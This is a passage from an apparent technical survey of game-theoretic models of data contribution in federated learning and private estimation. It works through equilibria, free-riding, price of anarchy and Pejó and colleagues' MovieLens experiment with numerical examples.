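Now suppose each hospital gives about 8.5 records, for the same total of 85. Each one gets the accuracy of 0.266 at a privacy cost of only 0.034, for a payoff of 0.232. One more record would add √k · M^(−3/2) to accuracy, which at M = 85 is 0.004, the same as its privacy cost. Records beyond that would add less than they cost, and withdrawing records would lose more accuracy than it saved in privacy cost, so no hospital wants to give more or less. A hospital that withdrew completely would have no privacy cost, but the others' 77 records would give it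 an accuracy of 0.229, slightly below its current payoff of 0.232. This is therefore an equilibrium too, and all ten hospitals prefer it.

The total is the same as the lone hospital's 85 because every hospital weighs one more record the same way, whoever supplied the rest. Only the number of hospitals that bear the privacy loss differs. If a hospital expects T records from the others and tops the pool up to 85, its payoff is −0.076 + 0.004T, which is positive once T exceeds 19. A hospital that expects fewer gives nothing. If each hospital had only 20 records, as may happen with a rare tumour, it would contribute only if it expected about 33 from the others, more than any single partner could supply.

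Karimireddy and colleagues state that if no participant would attempt a task alone, self-interested participants will collect no data for it together either. The calculation above contradicts this when costs are equal, but their conclusion holds when costs differ. An extra record adds the same accuracy for everyone, so gain and cost can balance only for the hospital with the lowest cost. Hospitals with higher costs withdraw, leaving that hospital to decide alone. The 85-record equilibrium therefore needs at least two hospitals tied for the lowest cost, which would hardly ever happen in practice.

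Contribution becomes less fragile when each hospital has a limited number of records. If each has at most 20 and their costs differ slightly, the hospitals with the lowest costs can contribute all their records while the next one supplies the remaining records needed. A privacy cost that rises faster than the number of records has a similar effect because it discourages any one hospital from supplying everything.

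### Can universal refusal be ruled out?

Chessa and colleagues reach an apparently opposite result: universal refusal cannot be an equilibrium. In their game, the variance of the estimate is one divided by the sum of the reported precisions, so if nobody reports, the variance and everyone's loss are infinite. Any one person can then make their loss finite by reporting with any precision above zero, because the privacy they give up adds only a finite amount to it.

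It is unrealistic to assume an infinite loss when nobody contributes to something like a study of average blood pressure. Chessa and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the result is not an artefact of that assumption, since it still holds when the loss without data is finite but exceeds the privacy cost. More precisely, the loss has to exceed the privacy cost plus the loss from the error that remains after one person has reported.

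A version of their game shows how bad having no estimate must be for somebody to report. Let each person's loss be the variance of the estimate plus a privacy cost of 4λ², with σ² = 1. A person who reports alone does best with a precision of λ = 0.5, which gives a variance of 2 and a privacy cost of 1, for a total loss of 3. If the loss from having no estimate is greater than 3, somebody will report. If it is only 2.5, nobody reporting is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for ten people to each report with a precision of about 0.11, which gives each a loss of 0.97. So when the loss from having no estimate is finite and modest, the game has the same two outcomes as the example of the ten hospitals.

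Whether universal refusal is stable also depends on why the loss is finite. In the version above, people without an estimate suffer a fixed loss, and one noisy report may not be worth its privacy cost. If instead the analyst adds new reports to an earlier study that estimated the average with variance V, even a very noisy report reduces the variance, at an initial rate of V² per unit of precision. Since the first small increase in precision has almost no privacy cost in this game, somebody always gains by reporting a little, however good the earlier study was. If the privacy cost were cλ instead, universal refusal would be stable whenever wV² ≤ c.

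An older result by Ioannidis and Loiseau makes the dispute look smaller still. In their game, the analyst fits a line or a more complex linear model to the reports, and universal refusal is an equilibrium when the model has two or more coefficients. For example, a line relating blood pressure to age has a slope and a starting level, and infinitely many lines pass through one patient's point. A single report therefore leaves the error infinite, so nobody has a reason to be the first to contribute. The other paper reaches a different conclusion about universal refusal because its analyst estimates an average, and one reading is enough for that, even if the estimate is poor.

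Ioannidis and Loiseau call these equilibria trivial and set them aside, since small changes to the model remove them. One change limits the noise that people may add, so nobody can refuse altogether. Another assumes that enough people always report, regardless of their own interest. Both changes are reasonable for a compulsory census or a study with committed volunteers. But a voluntary study that is still looking for its first participants doesn't know whether anyone will contribute, and both changes assume that some people will.

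Besides the fallback of training alone, Pejó and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to accuracy being a public good in Chessa and colleagues' game and a private one in theirs. The fallback matters, but whether accuracy is a public good does not seem decisive. The ten hospitals all receive the same model, as do the people in Ioannidis and Loiseau's regression, and universal refusal is stable in both cases. Stability depends on how much one participant can improve its own position by contributing when nobody else does. A lone contributor can escape an infinite loss in Chessa and colleagues' game but can gain nothing in Pejó and colleagues' game.

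This also exposes a weakness in the result of Chessa and colleagues. When only one person reports, the published estimate is a reading that person already has, perhaps with noise added. If people could use their own readings as estimates, a lone report would bring them no benefit, and universal refusal would be stable again. Bassily and colleagues build their game this way, with a participant's own data point as the outside option. Chessa and colleagues' result still holds if the benefit comes from what the analyst does with the estimate, such as developing a treatment, which a patient can't do alone.

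### What talk and trust can change

If a hospital would withhold even when certain that all the others would share, promises cannot get it to share. In the example with ten averages, a party that fully trusts the other nine gets 0.6 by withholding and 0.4 by sharing, so its own promise to share is not credible. It might still share out of goodwill, since sharing lowers its own payoff by 0.2 but raises the combined payoff of the other nine by about 0.26. Without goodwill, the parties need a rule that makes access depend on sharing, as the protocol of Tsoy and colleagues does.

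Communication can help when a hospital would contribute if it expected the others to. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) describes such expectations as self-fulfilling. Clients share a forecast of how much data the coalition will have, and each joins if it would gain from a coalition with that much data. If those who join bring at least as much data as forecast, there is an equilibrium at that level or higher. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) has a similar result for repeated rounds, where participation above a tipping level does not fall back to a low equilibrium. Announcing that enough hospitals have signed up could therefore be enough to get that many to join.

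The network-effects result assumes that expecting more data never leads participants to contribute less. This assumption fits hospitals deciding whether to join better than hospitals deciding how much to give. In the ten-hospital example, a hospital that expects 20 records from the others wants to add about 65, but one that expects 85 wants to add none. Such hospitals have to agree on how much each gives as well as on the total.

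The agreement may also need a lot of trust. Suppose each of the ten hospitals chooses between giving its agreed 8.5 records and giving nothing, and fears that the other nine will all give nothing. Compared with giving nothing, giving its share leaves a hospital only 0.003 better off if the others give theirs and 0.034 worse off if they don't, so it must be more than 92% sure that they will. If two of the hospitals supplied all 85 records equally, each would have to be only about 64% sure of the other, because neither could free-ride without the pool falling below the minimum.

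Excluding hospitals that give nothing has a similar effect. The two hospitals from the stand-alone example gain 0.059 in accuracy, but only if both contribute. If each considers revealing its records as bad as losing 0.03 in accuracy, a hospital that is slightly more than 51% sure its partner will contribute should contribute too.

Karimireddy and colleagues note that nobody contributing remains an equilibrium even under their proposed reward scheme, but they consider it unlikely because everyone would be worse off. That seems too optimistic for hospitals that begin with no shared data and know little about one another, since the same reasoning would make a 92% level of trust easy to reach. Their other suggestion, that the organiser commit some data of its own, is stronger. In the ten-hospital example, 20 records from the organiser would be enough to make contributing worthwhile for at least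 one hospital.

An agreement to take part does not settle how much noise each member adds. Bassily and colleagues find that members who choose their own privacy level can protect themselves so strongly that a large coalition never forms, and a coalition can also fall apart if each member's privacy depends on how many others stay.

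## How much do self-interested contributors give, and how far is that from the best joint outcome?

Once contributing something is better than contributing nothing, each contributor still has to decide how much to give. The precision game of Chessa and colleagues has an exact answer when everyone is alike. Each of N people chooses the precision λ of a reading that goes into an estimated average, and the variance of the estimate is 1/Λ, where Λ is the sum of all the precisions. Each person i tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

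loss_i = c·λ_i^s + w/Λ.

The first term is the privacy cost and the second is the harm from an inaccurate estimate. The exponent s is at least 2 and sets how steeply the privacy cost rises with precision. Doubling the precision multiplies that cost by 4 if s = 2 and by 8 if s = 3.

### Solving the precision game

If person i raises λ_i a little, the privacy cost rises at the rate c·s·λ_i^(s−1) and the harm from inaccuracy falls at the rate w/Λ². It pays to keep raising λ_i until the two rates are equal:

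c·s·λ_i^(s−1) = w/Λ².

The right side is the same for everyone, so identical people choose the same precision λ, and Λ = Nλ. Substituting this and solving for λ gives

λ* = (w/(c·s·N²))^(1/(s+1)).

If the formula gives more than 1/σ², the upper limit on precision, everyone simply reports the true reading.

Now suppose the N people could agree on a common precision that minimises the sum of their losses. An extra unit of precision from one person reduces the harm to all N of them, so the balance becomes c·s·λ^(s−1) = N·w/Λ², and the social optimum is

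λ_opt = (w/(c·s·N))^(1/(s+1)).

This is N^(1/(s+1)) times the equilibrium precision. With N = 100, s = 2 and c = w = σ² = 1, the outcomes per person are as follows.

| | Precision λ | Harm from inaccuracy | Privacy cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.037 | 0.271 | 0.001 | 0.273 |
| Social optimum | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| Everyone reports the true reading | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 1.010 |

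In equilibrium, the hundred noisy reports are about as informative as 3.7 exact ones, and at the social optimum they are about as informative as 17. The social optimum still involves a lot of noise, with a standard deviation about 2.2 times the natural spread of the readings, compared with about 5.1 times in equilibrium. Full disclosure gives the most accurate estimate, but it leaves everyone worse off than the equilibrium does.

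The social optimum is not stable. If the other 99 people report with precision 0.171, the hundredth does best with a precision of about 0.002, which cuts that person's loss from 0.088 to 0.059. The estimate becomes only slightly less accurate, but the other 99 people's losses rise by 0.058 in total, twice the hundredth person's gain.

If people place little weight on privacy and the group is small, the gap disappears. With c = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, everyone in a group of up to seven reports their true reading in equilibrium, which is also the best joint outcome. In groups of 8 to 50, true readings are still the joint optimum, but each person adds noise in equilibrium.

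### Why there is only one equilibrium

The calculation assumed that identical people choose the same precision. To show that no other equilibrium exists, Chessa and colleagues use a function that counts everyone's privacy cost but counts the harm from inaccuracy only once:

Φ = c·λ_1^s + … + c·λ_N^s + w/Λ.

When person i changes λ_i, the other people's privacy costs stay the same, so Φ changes by the same amount as person i's own loss. A game with such a function is a *potential game*, and Φ is its potential. At an equilibrium, nobody can reduce their own loss by acting alone, so no change to a single λ can reduce Φ.

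Φ is also strictly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. From any other point, at least one person can lower Φ by changing their own λ, so the lowest point is the only equilibrium. Swapping the choices of two identical people leaves Φ unchanged, so the lowest point must give them the same precision.

The group does worse than it could because the potential Φ contains the accuracy term w/Λ only once, while the sum of everyone's losses contains it N times. Self-interested people therefore act like a single planner who gives accuracy only 1/N of the importance it has for the group.

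Ioannidis and Loiseau add that people who keep switching to their best responses reach this equilibrium from any starting point with a finite variance. The argument also works if people have different accuracy weights, because dividing each person's loss by their own weight w doesn't change their best choice.

For the equilibrium to be unique, the privacy cost must be strictly convex, so that each further unit of precision adds more to it than the one before. The harm when nobody reports must also be infinite. If it is finite and modest, everyone refusing to report can be a second equilibrium, as in the example of ten people who each lose 2.5 without an estimate.

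### When only the cheapest contributor gives

With s = 1, every unit of precision costs the same amount c, and the outcome is very different. A person with cost c_i wants to report more as long as w/Λ² is above c_i. The people with the lowest cost, c_min, therefore keep adding precision until

Λ = √(w/c_min),

and nobody with a higher cost reports anything. With c = w = 1, the total precision is 1, whether there are a hundred people or a million. The joint optimum for a hundred is a total of 10. The loss per person is 1.01 in equilibrium and 0.20 at the optimum.

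If several people tie for the lowest cost, they can divide the total among themselves in any way. Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources*. Convex costs guarantee that an equilibrium exists, strictly convex costs guarantee that it is unique, and if there are several equilibria, they all give equally accurate estimates.

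The change from s = 2 to s = 1 is gradual. Each person's precision is proportional to c_i^(−1/(s−1)). Someone whose c is 10% higher than another person's reports with 9% less precision if s = 2, but with 61% less if s = 1.1. As s approaches 1, even a tiny difference in c makes the person with the lowest c do nearly all the reporting.

We therefore need to know which exponent describes real privacy concerns. Of the cost functions compared earlier, Chessa and colleagues' implies an exponent above 1. When the noise is large, Tsoy and colleagues' implies 1 and Bassily and colleagues' implies 1/2. The formula for λ* doesn't apply at s = 1/2. With that exponent and c = w = σ² = 1, there is an equilibrium in which one person reports the true reading and everyone else reports nothing.

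The free-riding theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues gives the same result for numbers of records. If everyone receives the full model, then in equilibrium the participant with the lowest cost supplies what it would have collected alone, and the others supply nothing. The others would have stopped at a smaller dataset on their own, so the pool already holds more data than they would choose to collect. The theorem doesn't determine how participants tied for the lowest cost would divide the work, and it places no limit on how many records the lowest-cost participant has.

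The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, which is fair for the amount of data but less so for the payoffs. In an example with ten hospitals and the accuracy curve used earlier (a = 0.95, k = 10, w = 1), the lowest cost per record is 0.0001 and the other hospitals' costs are slightly higher.

| | Records | Accuracy | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1,000 | 0.750 | 7.40 |
| Social optimum | 4,642 | 0.857 | 8.11 |

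The joint optimum uses more than four times as much data as self-interested hospitals contribute, but the sum of payoffs is only about 10% higher because the accuracy curve is already flattening. The hospital that loses least by sharing a record would also object, because it would have to supply all 4,642 records, which would reduce its own payoff from 0.65 to 0.39. The others would have to compensate it somehow.

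### Games in which nobody can settle

Both games above have a *pure* equilibrium, in which each contributor makes one definite choice. A standard theorem guarantees one when choices lie in a closed, bounded range and each payoff is continuous and has a single peak in the contributor's own choice. A minimum dataset breaks the last condition, because the payoff falls, rises and then falls again. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium still exists if accuracy changes smoothly and with diminishing returns once it is above zero. This equilibrium may not be unique, and the ten hospitals that needed 85 records between them had two.

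If participants need different data, there may be no pure equilibrium at all. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three participants, who could be hospitals treating three conditions:

| | Condition A | Condition B | Condition C | What it needs in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | none | A scan of B |
| Hospital 2 | none | 1/3 | 2/3 | A scan of C |
| Hospital 3 | 2/3 | none | 1/3 | A scan of A |

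The fractions are shares of each hospital's scans. In the worst case, the model misclassifies every condition that is missing from the training data. Each hospital accepts an error rate of up to one third on its own patients, so it needs the pool to include its most common condition. It is satisfied if this happens with a probability of at least one third. (That is an unrealistically low standard, but it keeps the proof short.)

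A random scan from hospital 1 shows condition B with probability 2/3, which satisfies hospital 1. A random scan from hospital 2 shows B with probability 1/3, which is also just enough for it. Hospital 1 therefore contributes only if hospital 2 does not. Likewise, hospital 2 contributes only if hospital 3 does not, and hospital 3 only if hospital 1 does not. If hospital 1 contributes, hospital 3 withholds, so hospital 2 contributes, and hospital 1 would then rather withhold. If hospital 1 withholds, hospital 3 contributes, so hospital 2 withholds, and hospital 1 would then rather contribute. Whatever the three choose, at least one wants to change.

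There is still a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each hospital chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The paper proves that one always exists, because no participant would supply more than it needs to meet its target alone, which leaves finitely many options. If meeting the target is worth 1 and a scan costs 0.2, each hospital contributes with probability 0.8 and gets an average payoff of 0.8. A given hospital gets no useful scan about 4% of the time. If two hospitals always contributed, all three would meet their targets and the average payoff would be 0.87.

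The example combines hard targets with differences in data. If the three hospitals had the same mix of patients, a scan would be equally useful to all of them, and an arrangement where one hospital contributes and the other two free-ride would be stable. It is hard to know what real hospitals would do in this situation, but they might take turns or sign a contract.

### Measuring the loss from self-interest

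Economists compare an equilibrium with the joint optimum by dividing its total loss by the lowest possible total loss. This ratio is called the *price of stability* for the best equilibrium and the *price of anarchy* for the worst. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium has the lowest possible total loss.

The price of stability and the price of anarchy can be far apart. In the earlier example of two hospitals with opposite shares of two conditions, one scan from each was an equilibrium, and so was 149 scans from one hospital alone. If every scan costs the same, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 149/2, or 74.5. The hospitals could avoid that loss by communicating better. The precision game has only one equilibrium, so the two prices are equal and communication would not help. With a hundred people and s = 2, both are 0.273/0.088, or about 3.1.

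Ioannidis and Loiseau prove that the price of stability in games of this kind is at most N. The equilibrium minimises Φ, so Φ is no larger there than at the social optimum. At the social optimum, Φ is no larger than the total loss, because Φ includes the harm from inaccuracy once instead of N times. For the same reason, the total loss in equilibrium is at most N times Φ. The equilibrium loss is therefore at most N times the lowest possible loss.

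When the privacy cost has the form c_i·λ^s, a much tighter bound of N^(1/(s+1)) holds, which is 4.6 for a hundred people with s = 2. For identical people estimating an average, the exact value is the bound multiplied by (s + 1/N)/(s + 1), so the bound is about twice the exact value for linear costs and becomes more accurate as s grows. The exact value is largest for linear costs, at about 5 for a hundred people. With steeper costs, people's choices depend less on how much others benefit, so the selfish choice is closer to the joint one.

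The ratio depends on what counts as a loss, so ratios from different papers are hard to compare. For the ten hospitals above, dividing the optimal payoffs by the equilibrium payoffs gives 1.10. If losses are instead measured from an ideal in which every hospital has accuracy 0.95 at no cost, dividing the equilibrium losses by the optimal losses gives 1.51.

Procaccia and colleagues show that with hard targets and different data, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In their construction, Bob's records contain a rare case that can show whether any of Alice's many rare cases needs a different label. Bob already meets his target with no data, so he contributes nothing, and Alice has to sample until she has seen all of her rare cases. The gap grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error rate Alice and Bob accept (not the privacy parameter). If they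 want 95% confidence and accept one error in a million, the equilibrium takes roughly 1.8 times as many records as the optimum.

### Fitting a line instead of an average

In the regression game of Ioannidis and Loiseau, each person has a list x_i of public features, such as age and weight, and the precisions combine into a matrix

A = λ_1·x_1x_1ᵀ + … + λ_N·x_Nx_Nᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the inverse of A are the variances of the model's estimated coefficients. If the only feature is the constant 1, the model is an average, A equals Λ, and the game is the same as before.

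The bound depends on how people measure the model's inaccuracy. If they care about the sum of the variances, it is N^(1/(s+1)), as for an average. If they care about the sum of the squares of all the entries in the inverse matrix, it is N^(2/(s+2)). For a hundred people, the bounds are:

| Exponent s | Sum of variances | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

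These bounds hold even when people have different features and cost factors c_i, but they compare the optimum only with the equilibrium in which the analyst can fit the model. If the model has two or more coefficients, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone refuses to contribute. The loss there is infinite, which makes the price of anarchy infinite.

Ioannidis and Loiseau left open whether the price of anarchy grows more slowly than N for every convex privacy cost. Roussillon and colleagues later settled this for costs that start at zero, in a version of the game where people don't know one another's features. If the loss is the sum of the variances, the price is at most √N. Their game avoids the infinite price because the loss depends on the average features people expect, so a single person can make the loss finite.

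With linear costs, whether someone contributes also depends on their features. Suppose participants are 30, 50 or 70 years old, and the analyst codes these ages as −1, 0 and 1 before fitting a line. The youngest and oldest participants reveal most about the slope. If these two groups supply all of the precision Λ in equal parts, one more unit from either group reduces everyone's loss by 2w/Λ², while a unit from a 50-year-old reduces it by only w/Λ². The two groups add precision until their gain from another unit equals its cost c. A 50-year-old would then gain only c/2 from a unit, so the 50-year-olds report nothing.

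Roussillon and colleagues prove that, with linear costs, this division is efficient in its proportions. People spread their precision over the different features as a statistician free to design the study would, but they supply too little in total. With convex costs, everybody gives something, including people whose data the statistician would not use. In a simulation with a cubic curve, people in the middle of the range reported most precisely when s was 1.2 or 3, although the ideal design put no weight there.

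The paper's main result is about how quickly the error shrinks. If everyone reports with a fixed precision, the variance falls in proportion to 1/N. Self-interested people each report less precisely in a larger group, so with identical costs λ^s, and with the sum of the variances as the loss, it falls only in proportion to

N^(−(s−1)/(s+1)).

For s = 2 this is N^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to a tenth takes a thousand times as many people instead of ten times. For s = 1 the exponent is zero and the variance doesn't fall. When people have different costs, the paper proves upper and lower bounds instead of an exact rate. If all the costs rise faster than linearly, the error still goes to zero, but more slowly than 1/N.

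The standard way to combine the reports is generalised least squares, which gives more weight to more precise reports and is the best unbiased linear method when the precisions are fixed. Ioannidis and Loiseau proved that it remains the best when people choose their own precision, but only compared with methods whose difference from it does not depend on the chosen precisions. According to Roussillon and colleagues, later work found that other methods in the same class can improve on it, but only by a factor that does not grow with N.

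Giving every report equal weight is practical because the analyst doesn't need to know how much noise each person added. For identical people estimating an average, it leads to the same equilibrium, because one person's extra precision reduces the variance at the rate 1/(N²λ²) under both methods. When people differ, equal weighting is riskier because one participant who cares a lot about privacy, and so adds a lot of noise, can ruin the estimate for everyone.

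### When the equilibrium is also the best outcome

These results suggest that self-interested groups contribute too little except in special cases. Yi and colleagues, however, study a game where parties choose between joint and local training, and find that the equilibria in which a group trains together are exactly the outcomes with the lowest total loss.

In the earlier example, 25 parties each have a loss of 7.9 when training alone, and neighbouring means are half a unit apart. Suppose the means are one unit apart instead. If k parties join, each has a loss of 7.9/k plus the distance between its own mean and the group's average. In equilibrium, 15 neighbouring parties join. The outermost members have a loss of about 7.5, slightly below the 7.9 they would have alone, while the next party along would have a loss of about 8.0 if it joined. The total loss for all 25 parties is 142.9, and no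 other number of participants gives a lower total.

Joining affects the other members in two ways, and the effects happen to nearly cancel. A sixteenth member would bring more data, which would reduce the other fifteen members' losses by 0.49 in total. It would also pull the group's average towards its own data, which would increase their distances from the average by 0.50 in total. A party at the edge of the group that considers only its own interest therefore makes almost exactly the decision that is best for everyone. In the precision game, by contrast, one person's extra precision only benefits the others, so nothing offsets the incentive to give too little.

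The cancellation depends on the parties having equal amounts of data and evenly spaced means, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that uneven spacing might change the result. Their proof also requires the equilibrium number of participants to be unique and odd, and it excludes the equilibrium in which nobody joins, where the total loss is 197.5. In this example, the price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is about 1.4.

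The rules about what parties can do matter even more. A party that joins must contribute all its data without noise, and one that stays out gets only its own model, so parties cannot join and give too little, or free-ride from outside. The model also gives joining no privacy cost, but the equilibrium can still be the best joint outcome when one is added. With a cost of 2 for each party that joins, groups of 11 neighbours are an equilibrium, and 11 is still the best number for all 25 parties together.

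That changes if parties that stay out can use the shared model. An outermost member of the group of 11 has a loss of 7.7, including its privacy cost, if it stays in. If it left and used the model trained by the other ten, its loss would be 6.3. Even the party in the middle, whose data fit the group best, would reduce its loss from 2.7 to 0.8 by leaving.

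## What changes when accuracy counts for more?

People who care more about accuracy contribute more in most of these games, but how much more varies widely. If every participant's accuracy weight w doubles, each person in the precision game with s = 2 reports about 26% more precisely. A lone hospital whose accuracy follows the learning curve of Karimireddy and colleagues contributes about 59% more records. In other models, the same doubling has no effect or moves a contributor from sharing nothing to sharing everything.

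### Where the percentages come from

A contributor keeps adding until the privacy loss from one more unit is as large as the accuracy gain. Doubling w, the weight on accuracy, doubles the value of that gain, so the contributor adds more until the two are equal again. If x is the contribution, and one more unit brings a gain proportional to w/x^p and a loss proportional to x^q, the two are equal when x^(p+q) is proportional to w. The contribution therefore grows in proportion to w^(1/(p+q)).

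In the precision game, the gain from further precision is w/Λ². When everyone's precision rises together, this gain falls with the square of λ, so p = 2. With s = 2, the cost of a further unit rises in proportion to λ, so q = 1 and precision grows with the cube root of w. On the learning curve, the gain from another record is w√k · m^(−3/2) and every record costs the same. That makes p = 3/2 and q = 0, so the exponent is 2/3. Other privacy costs give other exponents:

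| Model | Privacy cost grows with | Exponent of w | Effect of doubling w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision game | λ² | 1/3 | +26% |
| Precision game | λ⁵ | 1/6 | +12% |
| Learning curve | √m | 1 | +100% |
| Learning curve | m | 2/3 | +59% |
| Learning curve | m² | 2/5 | +32% |

A contributor responds less to w when privacy cost rises more steeply with the number of records. The 59% figure depends on the assumption that every record adds the same privacy cost, which the evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

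A person responds much more strongly when only their own w doubles than when everyone's does. In a group of a hundred with s = 2, doubling one person's w makes their report about 99% more precise. The total precision barely changes, so the gain from adding to it barely falls. When all hundred people double their w, each person's extra precision makes everyone else's less valuable.

In both models, doubling everyone's w reduces the remaining error by about 21%, whether that is the variance of the estimate or the accuracy lost to limited data. The lone hospital from the earlier example goes from 1,000 records to 1,587, and its accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.791. To halve the error, w would have to be eight times as large.

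As people care more about accuracy in the precision game, the equilibrium precision and the jointly best precision grow with the same power of w, so the ratio between them stays the same. A hundred people still report 4.6 times less precisely than would be best for the group. The gap closes only when people have no noise left to remove. With c = σ² = 1, reporting true readings is best for the group once w reaches 200, but self-interested people do so only once w reaches 20,000.

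### What makes a contribution jump

These responses are smooth because the payoff has a single peak that moves gradually as w rises. It has that shape if each additional record adds less accuracy than the one before and at least as much privacy cost. Huang and colleagues assume both, and support the first with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which accuracy rose more and more slowly as clients contributed more data.

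A minimum dataset disrupts this pattern by causing the jump between zero and about 100 records described earlier. With k = 10 and c = 0.0001, a lone hospital makes that jump when w reaches about 0.03, and its contribution then grows smoothly. If the hospital has only 500 records, it contributes all of them once w reaches 0.35, and raising w further has no effect.

With a fixed accuracy target, w determines only whether a participant contributes enough to meet the target or contributes nothing. Suppose a hospital needs to give 149 scans to meet a target of the kind Procaccia and colleagues study. It gives all 149 if meeting the target is worth more to it than the privacy it would lose, and none otherwise. It has no reason to give a 150th, however much it values the target.

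When parties can only join or stay out, no party can raise its contribution gradually as accuracy counts for more, but the group can still grow in steps. The game of Yi and colleagues has no accuracy weight, but we can add one by multiplying each party's reduction in loss by w. In the earlier example with 25 parties, means one unit apart and a privacy cost of 2 for joining, no group is stable until w reaches about 0.45, when a group of four becomes stable. The stable size is 11 at w = 1 and 13 at w = 2, and it never exceeds 15, because a sixteenth party would get a worse model by joining than by training alone.

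The option of training alone can also make contributions jump. If a hospital keeps most of its scans out of the joint training, the joint model may suit its patients less well than its own model. The first scans it contributes then reveal private information without giving it a better model. It has to contribute enough for the joint model to outperform its own before w matters.

### Two cut-offs

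Pejó and colleagues prove two cut-offs for the ratio c/w that fit this behaviour. A party's best response is no protection (p = 0) when c/w is at or below the lower cut-off, and full protection (p = 1), which means training alone, when c/w is at or above the upper one. As w rises, c/w falls, so a party that starts above the upper cut-off can end up sharing without any protection.

The paper defines the lower cut-off as some ratio of zero or more, but its proof covers only a party with c = 0. This leaves open whether a party with even a slight privacy concern ever shares without protection. Both cut-offs also depend on what the partner does. If the partner fully protects its data, the party's best response is to do the same at any ratio above zero.

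We can find the actual cut-offs by comparing payoffs. Let b(p) be the accuracy benefit at protection level p, with the partner's choice fixed, and suppose the privacy loss falls in a straight line from c at p = 0 to nothing at p = 1. The payoff is then

u(p) = w · b(p) − c · (1 − p).

Sharing at level p beats training alone if c/w is below b(p)/(1 − p), so the upper cut-off is the largest value of that fraction. Sharing without protection beats sharing at level p if c/w is below [b(0) − b(p)]/p, so the lower cut-off is the smallest value of this second fraction.

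Whether the party ever chooses partial protection depends on how fast the benefit falls as protection increases. If protecting part of the data always removes more than that fraction of the benefit, partial protection is never worthwhile. The party then shares everything when c/w is below b(0) and nothing when it is above. If a little protection reduces accuracy only a little, there is a middle range of c/w in which the party partly protects its data.

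### Two parties with film ratings

To find out which case applies, Pejó and colleagues measured b(p) on two public sets of film ratings. After cleaning, the MovieLens set had 998,539 ratings of 3,260 films by 6,040 users. From the Netflix set, they used a random tenth of the users, which gave them 10,033,823 ratings of 16,395 films by 46,462 people. The researchers divided each set's users at random between two parties, so that both parties had ratings of the same films by different people.

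The two parties trained a recommender by matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers, in this case four. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to predict how far a user's rating of a film will differ from the average. Each party kept its users' numbers to itself, and the parties took turns updating the films' numbers. Each trained on 80% of its ratings and measured the prediction error on the rest. The published results are averages over three runs.

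Without protection, joint training beat training alone on both datasets, however unequally the researchers divided the users, and the party with less data gained more. The researchers then had only one party protect its data. That party held a quarter as much data as its partner, the same amount, or four times as much. The smaller its share, the more protection it could apply before the joint model became worse than the one it could train alone. So at the same c/w, a large party has more reason to leave than a small one. The researchers conclude that collaboration is practical only if one party has no privacy concerns, or if the two hold similar amounts of data and both have fairly low privacy weights.

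For the cut-offs, they split MovieLens equally between two parties and assumed one had no privacy concerns, like a company that sells joint training as a service. The other party could withhold ratings or add random noise to them. Its best choices were as follows.

| c/w | If it can withhold ratings | If it can add noise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.349 | Shares everything | Adds no noise |
| 0.349 to 0.990 | Shares everything | Adds noise at ε = 4 |
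| 0.990 to 1.150 | Trains alone | Adds noise at ε = 4 |
| Above 1.150 | Trains alone | Trains alone |

The party either shares all its ratings or withholds them all, and it switches at a ratio of 0.990, which equals the benefit of sharing without protection. The researchers also report that sharing everything beats withholding a part at any ratio up to 1.400. So by withholding a fifth of its ratings, the party would lose at least 0.28 of the 0.990 benefit, or 28%, while reducing its privacy loss by only 20%.

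Noise at ε = 4 also counts as a 20% reduction in privacy loss, but it lowers the benefit only from 0.990 to 0.920. Dividing the lost 0.070 by 0.2 gives the lower cut-off of about 0.35, and dividing 0.920 by 0.8 gives the upper cut-off of 1.150. With c fixed at 1, the party stays out until w reaches 0.87, shares at ε = 4 until w reaches about 2.87, and then shares without noise.

### How far to trust the cut-offs

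The benefit of 0.990 seems to be a percentage, meaning that joint training reduced the error by about 1%. Pejó and colleagues' 2018 text defines the benefit as the reduction in error divided by the error of training alone. Under that definition, a fraction of 0.990 would mean that joint training removed 99% of the error, which is not believable for film ratings. The 2019 version labels its graphs differently and divides by the improvement that training alone brings over an untrained model. In that case 0.990 could be a fraction, and joint training would roughly double the improvement. But the payoff formula in both versions divides by the error of training alone, which makes the percentage more likely. Either way, the cut-offs are in the units of this experiment, so a ratio of 0.990 here can't be compared with the c/w of 0.0032 in the learning-curve example.

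The middle outcome is less certain than the cut-offs. The researchers measured accuracy at a few levels of protection and joined the points with straight lines. This makes the payoff a series of straight lines too, so its highest point always falls on a measured level. The researchers note that this is why the best response moves in steps. With more levels in between, the party might reduce its noise gradually as w rises. The drop at 1.150 is more convincing because a benefit of 0.920 disappears there all at once.

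The party's choice also depends on how ε is converted into privacy loss. The researchers use p = 1/(ε + 1), which makes ε = 4 equal to p = 0.2, and say that this conversion has no deeper meaning. The conversion p = e^(−ε) also meets their requirements, but would make ε = 4 equal to p = 0.018. The noise would then reduce the privacy loss by less than 2% while still reducing the benefit by 7%, so the party would not choose ε = 4 at any ratio.

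Even if the stated guarantee holds, ε = 4 is weak protection. It lets one changed rating make an outcome about 55 times as likely, and it covers only a single rating, while the average MovieLens user had 165. The true guarantee is probably weaker, because the researchers based the noise on how much one rating can move the model's parameters but added it to the ratings themselves, which can differ by as much as 4 points. By the standard rule for such noise, the amount they describe guarantees only an ε above 10.

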